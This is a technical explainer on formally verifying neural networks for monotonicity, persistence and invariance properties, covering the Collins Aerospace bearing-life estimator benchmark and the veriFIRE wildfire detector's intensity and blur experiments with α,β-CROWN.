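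A specifier can also widen the order so that it compares more pairs, which makes monotonicity harder to satisfy. For example, to make recent readings count for more, the specifier can place $W$ above $V$ whenever the last $j$ readings of $W$ add up to at least as much as the last $j$ readings of $V$, for every $j$ from 1 to $k$. The pointwise order cannot compare (3, 3) with (1, 5), but this order ranks (1, 5) as worse, since 5 exceeds 3 and the totals are equal. For a linear estimator $c - w_1 x_1 - w_2 x_2$, monotonicity under the pointwise order requires both weights to be non-negative, and the wider order also requires $w_1 \le w_2$.

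### A property of k + 1 time steps

Temporal monotonicity compares two windows that share $k - 1$ time steps. Together they cover $k + 1$ steps, so a query about them should have the readings $u_1, \dots, u_{k+1}$ as its inputs. The forbidden condition is

$$R(u_2, \dots, u_{k+1}) > R(u_1, \dots, u_k).$$

With $n$ values per step and $k$ steps per window, the query has $n(k+1)$ unknowns. For a window of 20 steps with 20 values each, that is 420 unknowns, compared with 800 for two separate windows.

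The overlap matters for correctness as well as size. If the verifier treats the windows as independent, it may return a counterexample in which the second reading of the first window differs from the first reading of the second window. No bearing could produce that pair, because the two readings are the same measurement. An UNSAT answer would still be valid, because the independent query covers every overlapping pair, but a SAT answer might rely on impossible inputs.

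The verifier needs a two-copy network to compare two unknown windows, but a much smaller query is enough when the first window is recorded. If $W_t$ comes from the test data, $R(W_t)$ is a known number, as in anchored monotonicity, and only the newest step of the next window is unknown, which leaves $n$ unknowns. The result covers every continuation within the chosen range, but only for one step of one recorded history.

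A proof for all admissible histories of $k + 1$ steps extends to any length of time, because an estimate that cannot rise from one window to the next cannot rise over a longer sequence of windows.

### Alarm persistence

For a detector, the corresponding requirement is that an alarm must not lapse while the signal does not weaken. With a score $f$ and the threshold $\tau$, one version is

$$f(W_t) \ge \tau \ \text{ and } \ u_{t+1} \ge u_t \ \Longrightarrow\ f(W_{t+1}) \ge \tau.$$

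Persistence compares one moment with the next, rather than two versions of the same moment as detection preservation does. If the score never falls when readings rise, and the signal rises throughout the $k + 1$ steps, persistence follows by the same argument as before.

The condition $u_{t+1} \ge u_t$ concerns only the newest step, so the formula can be too strict. Suppose the score is the average of three readings and $\tau = 4$. The readings 2, 9, 3, 3, 3 give scores of about 4.7, 5 and 3. The alarm lapses at a step where the sensor stays at 3, so the network violates the formula. The lapse is reasonable, however, because the signal fell from 9 to 3 earlier. To allow such lapses, a specifier can apply the formula only when the signal is non-decreasing over all $k + 1$ steps.

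A change detector fails persistence even in the stricter setting. The toy network from the previous section scores the difference between two frames. If a fire raises the pixel from 3 to 4.2 and then burns steadily, the first step scores 1.2 and triggers the alarm at $\tau = 1.1$. In the next step both frames show 4.2, so the score drops to zero and the alarm stops. Elbit's preprocessing counteracts this problem. Persistence of the wildfire alarm depends on both the preprocessing and the network, so a query about the network alone cannot establish it.

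Ordinary software can also guarantee persistence by holding every alarm until an operator resets it. False alarms then persist too, which may be acceptable for a rare event but intolerable for a noisy detector.

### The Collins Aerospace life estimator

The most fully documented industrial case of monotonicity in sensor windows is the Collins Aerospace estimator for mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins studied it in the ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance) project, which examined how mathematical proof could support the approval of machine-learned components in aviation. According to the project's April 2023 report, EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, ground crews use the estimator's output for maintenance.

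Such an estimate is mainly useful for scheduling maintenance. Ladner and colleagues describe a move from servicing parts at fixed intervals to servicing them when their current and predicted condition calls for it. They say a life estimate could also inform pilots during flight. Monotonicity is a natural safety requirement here because overestimating a part's remaining life could leave a worn part in service.

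Kirov and colleagues verified the estimator's stability and monotonicity. They replaced properties over the whole input space with local properties at points in the test dataset, expressed as linear constraints for an existing verifier. They combined abstract interpretation with simulation-based falsification to resolve more and larger queries.

Abstract interpretation and relaxation both compute with sets that enclose the network's possible values, so they can prove a property. Simulation runs the network on many concrete inputs and can find a violation. A query remains open if the bound is too loose to prove the property and simulation finds no violation.

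*Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) presents the estimator as a test problem for other verification tools and includes trained networks, example properties, test data and the procedures that generate the properties. The version in the verifiers' competition has three convolutional networks that differ in number of filters and input size. All three use only convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLUs, and Collins trained them on the same recordings of component degradation during flight.

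The benchmark contains three kinds of property:

| Property | What the query covers |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Changes of 5 to 40% in 2 to 16 inputs around a test point |
| Monotonicity | Monotonic shifts of 5 to 20% from a test point |
| If-then | Given ranges for the inputs, an expected range for the life |

Documents differ in how they use "stability" and "robustness". Cofer's *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses "stability" for the response to small disturbances around training points and "robustness" for the response near the edge of the intended operating conditions. By these definitions, the competition's robustness queries are closer to stability.

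The monotonicity queries are local, which makes them a form of anchored monotonicity. For a recorded window $x_0$ and a set $S(x_0)$ of windows shifted towards more wear, such a query asks whether

$$R(x) \le R(x_0) \quad \text{for every } x \in S(x_0).$$

The competition report does not specify whether all readings in a channel move by one common percentage or each moves separately. With a common percentage, the query has one unknown per channel, and the set contains the bearing's next window only if each reading exceeds the previous one by that percentage. If each reading can move separately by up to 20%, the set contains the next window whenever no reading exceeds the previous one by more than 20% and the other channels stay constant. An UNSAT answer would then also prove temporal monotonicity for that step.

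A network that always outputs 100 hours is perfectly robust and satisfies both value and temporal monotonicity. The if-then properties exclude this trivial solution when two of them require different lifetimes, for example a long one for low vibration and a short one for high vibration.

In the 2026 competition, the benchmark had 62 queries. The properties held in 45 and failed in 17. Seven tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT, NNV, n2v and nnenum) settled all 62. The published results do not separate the three kinds of property, so we cannot tell from them how often monotonicity failed.

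Of the remaining tools, CORA proved all 45 properties that held but found none of the 17 counterexamples. SobolBox found all 17 counterexamples but proved only one property, which took 994 seconds. Agate, an early prototype, was penalized on each of the 17 violated properties.

The best tools were fast. After subtracting start-up time, α,β-CROWN took about one second for a typical proof and less than half a second for a counterexample. PyRAT took 1.34 seconds on the property that took SobolBox 994 seconds. By contrast, the best tool settled only 38 of 60 queries in a benchmark on the robustness of image classifiers.

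In 2023, EASA listed the scalability of formal methods as a challenge for machine learning. The 2026 results suggest that computing time is no longer the obstacle for the local queries in this benchmark. Verification is probably faster because the networks use only ReLU activations and the robustness queries change at most 16 of several hundred inputs. The results do not show that the tools could prove the same properties for every possible window. Kirov and colleagues left for future work an analytical bound on the error from replacing global properties with local ones.

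### When the requirement is wrong

A repair is the clearest exception to temporal monotonicity. After a mechanic replaces a bearing or its lubricant, the estimated life should rise, though it may do so gradually because the window still contains readings from before the repair. The $k$ successive comparisons whose $k + 1$ steps include the repair should be exempt. Alternatively, the system can clear the window and wait for $k$ new readings.

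Changes in load create a different problem. A bearing may vibrate more under a heavier load without being more worn, and the vibration falls when the load drops. If the lighter load continues, the bearing may last longer, and an estimator that was forbidden to raise its estimate would be wrong. Without information about operating conditions, the network may be unable to distinguish a worn bearing from a heavily loaded one. Ladner and colleagues mention the flight phase, the mission and the environment as possible additional inputs. A specifier can use these inputs to restrict value monotonicity to windows with the same operating conditions.

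Sensor noise breaks the assumption of a rising channel in almost any raw signal. If the noise has a known limit, however, value monotonicity and robustness together still give a useful guarantee. Suppose the true wear signal never falls and each reading differs from it by at most $\nu$. A later reading can then be lower than an earlier one by at most $2\nu$. For any later time $s \ge t$, adding $2\nu$ to every reading in $W_s$ gives a window that is at least as high as $W_t$ at each position, so

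$$R(W_s + 2\nu) \le R(W_t).$$

If robustness ensures that adding $2\nu$ to all readings changes the estimate by at most $\eta$, it follows that

$$R(W_s) \le R(W_t) + \eta.$$

The estimate may fluctuate by up to $\eta$, but the error does not accumulate over time, because the bound holds for any later step $s$. For the estimator $100 - 4(W_1 + W_2 + W_3)$ and noise of at most 0.25, $\eta$ is 6 hours.

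Another remedy is to give the network the highest reading so far instead of the current one. This running maximum cannot fall, so value monotonicity implies temporal monotonicity without any assumption about the sensor, as long as the other channels stay constant. But one false spike stays in the maximum until somebody resets it, and the system must also reset it after every repair.

The true remaining life of an unrepaired bearing under constant conditions only falls, but a good estimate of it may sometimes have to rise, even with a perfect sensor, because the estimate is a forecast from limited data. If an ambiguous pattern leads to a forecast of 50 hours and ten more hours of readings make 90 more plausible, temporal monotonicity rules out the correction. An operator who prefers caution can enforce temporal monotonicity outside the network by always displaying the lowest estimate so far.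 This works for any network, but the network itself needs value monotonicity to avoid predicting a longer life for a more worn bearing than for a less worn one.

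## Encoding signal intensity as a single network input

For one background $b$ and one target pattern $t$, which is taken to be zero in the earlier frame, the scaled fires $b + \alpha t$ with $\alpha$ between 1 and 2 form a straight line segment in the input space. Many verifiers accept only a box as the set of allowed inputs, with a separate lower and upper bound for each input, so they cannot take this segment. For example, NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support* documents a function that reads a VNN-LIB file and returns one list of lower bounds and one of upper bounds. The slides of the α,β-CROWN Team's *Clip and Verify* also start from a box around a point. The veriFIRE project solved the problem by making the intensity the network's only input.

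### Why a box contains too much

In the smallest box around the segment, each pixel of the current frame can vary independently between its values at $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$, so most images in the box are not scaled versions of the fire.

Suppose the background is zero and the fire pattern adds 1 to a centre pixel $p$ and 0.5 to its neighbour $q$. Scaling the pattern by $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 keeps the neighbour half as bright as the centre. The box contains every combination of $p$ from 1 to 2 and $q$ from 0.5 to 1, including $(1, 1)$, where the two are equally bright. A detector that measures contrast, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(p - q)$, scores $0.5\alpha$ on the scaled fires, which rises steadily from 0.5 to 1. Its lowest score on the box is 0, at $(1, 1)$. A verifier given the box will correctly return SAT for that query, but no change in the fire's intensity produces the counterexample.

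An UNSAT answer for the box would still be useful, because the box contains every scaled fire, but such answers become rare as the number of pixels grows. If the pattern brightens a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, the box has $2^{25}$ corners (about 34 million), and only two of them are scaled fires.

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) measures how much a single-parameter encoding improves certification for image classifiers. One of its tests changes the lightness of a whole photograph through a single parameter, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For one classifier of small colour photographs, using a box with a separate range for each pixel certified lightness changes of up to 0.001 on average. Adding a layer in front of the network that computes the image from the lightness parameter raised this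 to 0.047, and splitting the parameter's range into smaller parts raised it to 0.244. A grid search found misclassifications at 0.263 on average, so there was little room to improve on 0.244.

The restriction to boxes comes from particular tools, not from verification in general. The verifier in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) can handle any union of polytopes (regions with flat faces), which includes line segments. ModelVerification's *Input-Output Specification* lists the convex hull of a set of images as a possible input, and the hull of the images at $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$ is exactly the segment. VNN-LIB also allows arithmetic on input variables, so a query could require $q = 0.5\,p$ directly. But a tool that reads only a pair of bounds per input cannot use such a constraint, and a box query works in far more tools.

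### A linear layer in front of the detector

Refaeli and colleagues therefore move the scaling from the property into the network. For each background $b$ and target pattern $t$ they add a linear layer before the detector $f$:

$$L(s) = b + s\,\tilde t,$$

where $\tilde t$ is zero in the earlier frame and equals $t$ in the current one. The layer receives one number, the intensity factor $s$, and outputs all 1,250 pixel values of the window. The weight for each output is the pattern's value at that pixel, and the constant added to it is the background's value there. The combined network is

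$$h(s) = f(L(s)).$$

The allowed inputs are now the interval $[1, 2]$. An interval is a one-dimensional box, and the layer maps it exactly onto the segment of scaled fires. Since the layer is linear, the verifier can handle it without relaxation. The detector's trained weights do not change.

The new layer consists of 2,500 fixed, untrained numbers, half from the pattern (including its zeros) and half from the background. A different background or pattern needs a different layer, so the project creates a separate network for every background-target pair.

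The next step is to run the combined network once at $s = 1$ to get the baseline score, $y_{\text{base}} = h(1)$. The query then asks for a counterexample to anchored monotonicity:

$$s \in [1, 2] \quad\text{and}\quad h(s) < y_{\text{base}}.$$

The technique is older than veriFIRE. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) calls adding layers of this sort a popular idea and cites work going back to 2018. The paper's own layer has one input that controls how strongly an image is blurred, but the paper notes that it could take several. For a fire detector, two inputs could represent two fires in the same crop that grow independently, with $L(s_1, s_2) = b + s_1 \tilde t_1 + s_2 \tilde t_2$.

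The bearing estimator can use the same construction. To check that a uniform rise in vibration never increases the estimated life, an engineer can set $L(c) = V + c\,(1, \dots, 1)$, where $V$ is a recorded window of vibration readings and $c$ ranges over an interval that starts at zero. The engineer then requires that no estimate exceed the one for $V$. If the window has other channels, the layer keeps them at their recorded values.

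### The query for the toy network

The toy network from the section on stronger signals has one pixel per frame and scores their difference $d$. For the background $(3, 3)$ and the pattern $t = 1$, the new layer has weights $(0, 1)$ and constants $(3, 3)$:

$$L(s) = (3,\; 3 + s).$$

The difference between the pixels is then simply $s$. At $s = 1.5$, for instance, the layer outputs $(3, 4.5)$, so $d = 1.5$ and the score is $1.5 - 1.4 \times 0.3 = 1.08$. The baseline score is $h(1) = 1$. In the syntax of VNN-LIB 2.0, the query looks like this, apart from an opening line that gives the version:

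```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input S real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

; allowed intensities
(assert (>= S[0] 1.0))
(assert (<= S[0] 2.0))
; forbidden: a score below the baseline
(assert (< Y[0] 1.0))
```

Anyone who writes a query with the type `real`, which Roy and colleagues introduced, explicitly accepts a solver that ignores rounding. The last comparison has to be strict because $s = 1$ would otherwise count as a counterexample.

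The answer to this query is UNSAT, because the lowest score on the interval is the baseline score of 1.

For the background $(3, 3.2)$, the layer's constants become $(3, 3.2)$, and the last line of the query forbids scores below 1.2, the new baseline. The answer is now SAT, and every intensity strictly between 1 and 1.56 is a counterexample. A verifier may return any of them. At $s = 1.01$ the score is 1.196, which looks like a negligible drop, while at $s = 1.4$ it is 1.04. A returned counterexample proves that the score drops somewhere, but the worst drop may be much larger than the one at that counterexample.

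We can also use the same network to check detection preservation by replacing the baseline score in the last line of the query with the threshold $\tau$. For the second background and $\tau = 1.1$, the answer is SAT, because the system misses the fire at intensities between 1.25 and 1.46. For $\tau = 1$, it is UNSAT, although the score dips by the same amount. To tolerate drops of up to $\eta$ from the baseline, the engineer would replace the baseline score with $y_{\text{base}} - \eta$.

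### The 2026 experiment

Refaeli and colleagues applied this method to 2,011 two-frame crops from Elbit's infrared recordings and paired each crop with a target pattern. The detector has 92,481 parameters. It has three convolutional layers with 64 filters each, followed by two dense layers, in which every output depends on every input. A max-pooling layer after each convolution keeps only the largest value in each small patch, leaving 64 numbers for the dense layers.

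Each pair gave one query for α,β-CROWN, with intensities from 1 to 2. The queries ran as independent jobs on a cluster, each with one CPU and 64 GB of memory.

| Answer | Queries | Share | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSAT (property proved) | 1,134 | 56.39% | 236.8 s |
| SAT (counterexample found) | 877 | 43.61% | 211.6 s |
| All | 2,011 | 100% | 225.8 s |

Every query finished within five minutes. Together they took about 126 hours of computing, which a cluster can spread over many machines. Refaeli and colleagues say proofs took longer on average because a proof must cover the whole interval, but the difference is only about 25 seconds, or 11%. Stopping at the first counterexample often saves much more than that, so most of the time probably went into work common to both kinds of query, such as loading the network and computing initial bounds. The paper does not break the time down.

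Refaeli and colleagues caution that real industrial networks are often larger than this one. Brückner and Lomuscio's results suggest that large networks can still be verified when the query has a single input. They verified ResNet18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, against blurring and sharpening. With the smallest kernel and the mildest box blur, their tool proved robustness for 46 of 50 images and found counterexamples for the other four. None of their ResNet18 queries reached the 1,800-second limit. They found that blur strength affected the outcome much more than network size did.

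### Interpreting the proofs and counterexamples

Each of the 1,134 proofs covers one recorded scene and one pattern, and guarantees that a fire up to twice as strong as the baseline scores at least as high as the baseline. The guarantee holds for every intensity in that range, including those between the points of any test grid. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, give an example of what a grid can miss, using a network that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They varied only the distance to the other aircraft, and their exact method found a stretch of "strong left" advice inside a range of "weak left" that the samples they plotted for comparison had missed.

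Each proof covers only one exact background. A second recording of the same scene would contain different sensor noise, so the proof would not apply to it. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* argues that real corruptions often combine a structured change with independent noise, and proposes a framework for verifying both at once. In the wildfire query, an engineer could add a small noise term $e$ to the layer, so that $L(s, e) = b + s\,\tilde t + e$. But independent noise in every pixel would give the network 1,251 inputs instead of one, and the query would lose most of the advantage of the encoding.

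The 877 counterexamples are harder to interpret, because some may be harmless drops and the paper reports neither how large the drops were nor how many crossed the alarm threshold. The 43.61% is therefore not the rate of missed fires, which could be zero or higher. The 56.39% is not a detection rate either, since the system may have missed some of the baseline fires.

The missing numbers would probably take little computation to obtain. Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm, ExactLine, computes a network's output exactly along a line segment. It splits the segment wherever a ReLU switches on or off, or a different value becomes the largest in a max-pooling patch. The output is linear within each piece, so checking the ends of the pieces is enough, as it was for the toy network.

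Comparing the scores at the marked points would give the largest drop for each scene and the exact intensities at which the score crosses $\tau$. It would also prove or disprove pairwise monotonicity, which holds if and only if the scores never fall from one marked point to the next. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that ExactLine often finishes in seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. The wildfire detector's convolutional and hidden dense layers have 39,552 outputs in total, and ExactLine supports its layer types if its activations are ReLUs. A simpler option is to repeat the 877 queries with $\tau$ in place of the baseline score.

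It is also unclear how far the percentages extend to other scenes. If the 2,011 pairs were an independent random sample, the usual 95% interval for the share of provable pairs would be

$$0.564 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.564 \times 0.436}{2011}} \approx 0.564 \pm 0.022,$$

or roughly 54 to 59%. Crops from the same flight may show similar terrain under similar weather, however, and then they carry less information than the same number of unrelated crops. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the crops came in groups of 20 per flight and that results within a group had a correlation of 0.2. The variance would be larger by a factor of $1 + 19 \times 0.2 = 4.8$, and the interval would widen to about 52 to 61%. Refaeli and colleagues mention extensive flight logs from varying conditions, but they do not report how many flights the crops came from or how they selected them. Even a perfect random sample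 would describe only this detector with these simulated fires.

### Using the counterexamples

According to Refaeli and colleagues, the project uses the counterexamples to find the background textures or target configurations that cause the failures. It then adds more training examples of the difficult kind, which is called targeted data augmentation, and retrains the network. Counterexamples suit this purpose because each one specifies a complete input, so a developer can generate the image at the returned intensity, look at it and plot the score at nearby intensities.

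The paper gives no results of retraining, so there is no evidence yet that this process reduces violations. Repeating the same 2,011 queries on a retrained network would be a weak test, because the network might have learned those particular scenes. A better test would compare the old and new networks on scenes from flights set aside before the analysis began. It would also have to check detection and false alarm rates, since a network that gave every input the same score would pass the monotonicity queries.

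## Encoding blur and other nonlinear changes

Two cameras of the same model can record the same fire differently. The optics spread the light of a point-like fire over several pixels, and Refaeli and colleagues explain that production tolerances and variations in assembly give each unit a slightly different blur. The detector should work with every unit, so the second veriFIRE requirement is invariance to blur, meaning that the score must stay at or above the alarm threshold $\tau$ for every blur within known limits. The one-input layer for intensity is not enough to encode this, because it only scales a fixed pattern and blur changes the pattern itself.

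### Four parameters

The image of a small fire depends on its position within the pixel, $(x, y)$, and on the width of the blur, $\sigma$, which differs between units. The sensor's manufacturer supplies a function $\psi(x, y, \sigma)$ that returns 25 numbers, the distribution of the fire's energy over a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. Almost no energy falls outside this patch. Multiplying by the intensity $I$ gives the signal $\psi_I = I\,\psi(x, y, \sigma)$, and an insertion map $E_b$ plants it in the centre of the current frame of a background $b$. With $p = (x, y, \sigma, I)$ and $\mathcal{P}$ for the four-dimensional box of allowed values, the requirement is

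$$\forall p \in \mathcal{P}:\quad f(E_b(\psi_I(p))) \ge \tau.$$

Both position coordinates run from −0.5 to 0.5, which covers the whole central pixel. The ranges of $\sigma$ and $I$ are confidential. The project used random trials to find the lowest intensity, $I_0$, that the detector classifies satisfactorily, and took the highest, $I_1$, from the sensor's limits. For a fixed position and width, the requirement is detection preservation from $I_0$ upwards.

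To see how much position and width matter, suppose the blur is Gaussian. (The manufacturer's function comes from a simulation and may look different.) With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the column $j$ pixels from the centre receives the share

$$S_j(x, \sigma) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{j + \tfrac12 - x}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{j - \tfrac12 - x}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the energy. Rows follow the same formula with $y$, and each pixel gets the product of its row's share and its column's share. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and the fire is in the middle of its pixel, that pixel receives 47% of the energy. If $\sigma = 0.7$ and the fire is at the pixel's corner, the pixel receives only 18%, and so does each of the three neighbours that meet there. The same fire thus appears as one bright pixel in the first case and as a block of four dimmer ones in the second.

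The box leaves out two variations that could matter in use. The patch always goes in the centre of the crop, so a proof does not cover crops that the first network has centred on the wrong pixel. The box also varies only the fire's blur, while the background keeps the blur of the camera that recorded it. A different unit would have blurred the background's warm edges differently.

### A network in place of the blur function

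According to Refaeli and colleagues, the manufacturer's function involves nonlinear operations that current verifiers do not support as part of a network. Some tools do support nonlinear functions other than ReLU. Ladner and colleagues list trigonometric functions among those α,β-CROWN can bound, and a competition benchmark on power grids has sines and cosines inside the network. An engineer with a closed formula made of such functions might be able to encode it exactly in the query, but a simulation may have no such formula.

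The project therefore trained a surrogate network $B$ to approximate the function, using sampled values of the four parameters and the exact patch computed for each sample. The surrogate has four dense layers with 64, 128, 64 and 25 outputs. It has 18,521 parameters, about a fifth as many as the detector.

A fixed layer then adds the patch to the background, much as in the intensity encoding. Its weights carry the surrogate's 25 outputs to the central 5 × 5 pixels of the current frame. The combined network is

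$$g(p) = f(E_b(B(p))).$$

The query requires a score of at least $\tau$ for every $p$ in $\mathcal{P}$. One query per background is enough, because the surrogate generates all the patterns itself.

The α,β-CROWN team made a similar substitution in a competition benchmark on the stability of a flight controller. According to Ladner and colleagues, the team trained a shallow ReLU network to approximate a quadrotor's motion so that the verifier would not have to handle trigonometric functions.

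### Results of the blur experiment

Refaeli and colleagues again used α,β-CROWN. Each blur query ran on a GPU with a four-hour limit, whereas each intensity query had run on one CPU and finished within five minutes.

| Answer | Queries | Share | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSAT (property proved) | 548 | 27.3% | 8,014 s |
| SAT (counterexample found) | 212 | 10.5% | 43.5 s |
| Timeout | 1,251 | 62.2% | limit of 14,400 s |

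The paper gives the number of queries as 1,698 in its setup, one for each background in a subset of the collection, but its results refer to all 2,011 backgrounds. The three counts add up to 2,011, and the overall average time fits that number, so 1,698 is probably outdated.

That overall average of 2,188 seconds understates how long the queries took. It is the total time of the solved queries divided by all 2,011 queries, which counts every timeout as zero seconds. The 760 solved queries took about 5,791 seconds on average. If each timeout counts as the full four hours, the average over all queries is about 11,146 seconds, or just over three hours. On that basis, the whole experiment took roughly 6,200 GPU-hours, compared with about 126 CPU-hours for the intensity experiment.

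A SAT answer is also more informative here than it was for intensity, because the forbidden condition contains $\tau$. Each of the 212 counterexamples is therefore a fire within the operational range that the detector misses, provided the surrogate's patch is accurate enough. The project chose $I_0$ by random trials, and these answers suggest that it is too low for some backgrounds. A developer could check this by looking at the intensities of the counterexamples. If they are close to $I_0$, raising the promised minimum slightly might be enough, but a miss at a high intensity would point to a fault in the network.

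Because of the timeouts, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 10.5% of the backgrounds, if every timed-out query satisfies the requirement, to about 73%, if none do. It is probably nearer the lower end, because the searches that found a counterexample took less than a minute on average, while the unresolved queries ran for four hours without finding one. But rare counterexamples are hard to find, so a timeout does not guarantee that a particular scene satisfies the requirement. A longer time limit would probably turn some of the timeouts into proofs, since the completed proofs took more than two hours on average.

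### What a proof about the surrogate leaves open

The 548 proofs are about patches that the surrogate generates. To apply them to the manufacturer's function, we need to know how far the surrogate can differ from it. The surrogate's measured error was below the sensor's noise floor on both the training data and a held-out validation set, and Refaeli and colleagues conclude that the error is negligible relative to the noise.

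This would be a good argument in a statistical test of the detector, but a proof must cover every point in a continuous box. The held-out samples are only a finite number of those points, and the error may be larger between them. The paper also does not specify whether the reported error is an average or a maximum, and an average can be small even if a few patches are badly wrong.

The comparison with noise is also weak because the query uses one recorded background with fixed noise, so the proof does not show that the score tolerates a disturbance of that size. Small errors can add up across pixels. If a detector's score rises by 0.5 for each unit of brightness in any of the 25 pixels, an error of 0.01 in every pixel can change the score by 0.125. A surrogate patch that scores just above $\tau$ may then correspond to a real patch that scores below it.

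Counterexamples are easier to check. The verifier returns the four parameters, and an engineer can feed them to the manufacturer's function, plant the exact patch and run the detector once. If the score is still below $\tau$, the miss does not depend on the surrogate. The paper does not report running this check on any of the 212 counterexamples.

### Closing the gap with an error bound

Two steps would make the proofs hold for the manufacturer's function. The first is to prove a bound $\delta$ on the surrogate's error for every pixel and everywhere in the box:

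$$\forall p \in \mathcal{P},\ j = 1, \dots, 25:\quad |B_j(p) - \psi_{I,j}(p)| \le \delta.$$

Samples can support such a proof if we also know how fast the error can change. Suppose the error in any pixel changes by at most $L_i$ per unit of parameter $i$, and we evaluate it on a grid with spacing $h_i$ that includes the edges of the box. Every point of the box is then within $h_i/2$ of a grid point along each axis, so

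$$\text{error anywhere} \ \le\ \text{largest error on the grid} + \tfrac12 \sum_{i=1}^{4} L_i h_i.$$

In four dimensions, a plain grid with 101 points per axis has about 104 million points, and if each side of the box has length 1 and every $L_i$ is 1, the second term is still 0.02. Branch and bound needs fewer points because it refines the grid only where the bound is too large. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) applies this kind of optimisation, called Lipschitz optimisation, to geometric changes of an image.

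The constants $L_i$ may be the hardest part. The surrogate's constants follow from its weights, although they may be loose. Those for the manufacturer's function have to come from knowledge of the optics. In the Gaussian example, a sideways shift changes a pixel's share by at most about $0.4/\sigma$ per pixel of movement. If the function is a black box with no known limit of this kind, no finite number of samples can rule out a spike between them.

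The second step is to verify the detector for every patch within $\delta$ of the surrogate's output:

$$\forall p \in \mathcal{P},\ \forall e \in [-\delta, \delta]^{25}:\quad f(E_b(B(p) + e)) \ge \tau.$$

For any $p$, the exact patch equals $B(p) + e$ for some $e$ in this range, because $e$ is the surrogate's error at $p$. An UNSAT answer therefore also holds for the manufacturer's function. If that function may differ from the real optics by a known amount, the engineer can add that amount to $\delta$. Refaeli and colleagues report that, in laboratory measurements, this difference was negligible relative to the noise.

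The new query has 29 inputs instead of four, and the existing one already timed out on most backgrounds. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* gives some idea of the effect of a per-pixel margin, because it combines blur with independent changes of up to 0.04 in every pixel of an image. For horizontal motion blur, adding the margin reduced the number of cases α,β-CROWN proved from 135 to 50 out of 300. Counterexamples rose from 120 to 206, and timeouts hardly changed (45 without the margin and 44 with it). A margin for surrogate error affects only 25 pixels and should be much smaller than 0.04, so it should prevent fewer proofs.

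Alternatively, the engineer can keep the four-input query and raise its threshold. If a separate proof shows that errors of up to $\delta$ cannot change the score by more than $\kappa$, it is enough to prove $g(p) \ge \tau + \kappa$. This query is no larger than the original, but a $\kappa$ that holds for all patches may be so large that many correct detectors fail the stricter test.

Refaeli and colleagues leave verifying the surrogate to future work. Until then, the 548 results are proofs about the detector combined with the surrogate, and good evidence about the detector with the real blur.

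### Changes that a linear layer can express exactly

Many image changes need no surrogate, because for a fixed image they are linear in their parameters. Contrast and brightness are a simple case. If $c$ changes the contrast and $\beta$ the brightness of an image $x$, the result is

$$x' = (1 + c)\,x + \beta,$$

and a layer with the two inputs $c$ and $\beta$ computes it exactly. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, two ReLUs per pixel add the clipping, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1)$ equals $z$ within that range and stops at its ends. Mohapatra and colleagues use layers of this general kind not only for lightness but also for hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. For an infrared camera, $c$ and $\beta$ could represent gain and offset errors that vary from unit to unit.

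Haze works the same way. *DeepCert* (2021) models it as a mixture of the image and a uniform colour $C$,

$$x' = (1 - \epsilon)\,x + \epsilon\, C,$$

which is linear in the haze density $\epsilon$. An UNSAT answer for either encoding covers every parameter value in the range and depends on no trained approximation. It does depend on the formula being a good model of the camera or the weather.

A blur of the whole image can also be linear. Convolution replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours, and the table of weights is the kernel. Brückner and Lomuscio parameterise kernels for camera shake, box blur and sharpening so that one number controls the strength. For horizontal motion over three pixels, the weights at strength $z$ are

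$$\left(\tfrac{z}{3},\ 1 - \tfrac{2z}{3},\ \tfrac{z}{3}\right).$$

At $z = 0$ the image is unchanged, and at $z = 1$ each pixel becomes the average of three pixels. The weights sum to 1, so the blur does not brighten or darken a uniform area. The blurred image is linear in the weights, and the weights are linear in $z$, so a linear layer computes the blurred image exactly.

The intermediate strengths are mixtures of the sharp image and the fully blurred one, but a real blur of intermediate width or direction may look different. For example, no mixture of the kernels for motion at 0° and 45° reproduces motion at 30°. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* gives this example and solves the problem by giving each kernel entry its own variable. To cover all motion directions from 0° to 45° with a 5 × 5 kernel, it uses eleven variables, each between 0 and 1/5.

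This larger set contains the intermediate directions, but also blurs that no moving camera would produce. The eleven variables can sum to anything from 0 to 2.2, whereas the weights of a real blur sum to 1, so some of the resulting images differ in overall brightness from the original. For directions from 0° to 30°, α,β-CROWN proved 189 of 270 queries with mixtures of fixed kernels and found 48 counterexamples. With free entries, it proved only 98 and found 136 counterexamples. The paper attributes the additional counterexamples to intermediate angles and the regions around them. The counts do not show how many counterexamples involve a realistic blur, but a developer could find out by examining the kernels that the verifier returns.

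Free entries also make queries harder to settle. In a test with arbitrary kernels and a 30-second limit, α,β-CROWN timed out on 87 of 300 queries when 20% of the entries were free and on 168 when all of them were.

Neither kind of kernel suits the wildfire detector well. A kernel for the whole frame would blur the background a second time, since the recording camera has already blurred it. A kernel with free entries, applied only to a point-like fire, would give each of the 25 patch pixels an independent range. The set would include a patch with every pixel at its minimum, and this patch may be much fainter than any fire in the operational range.

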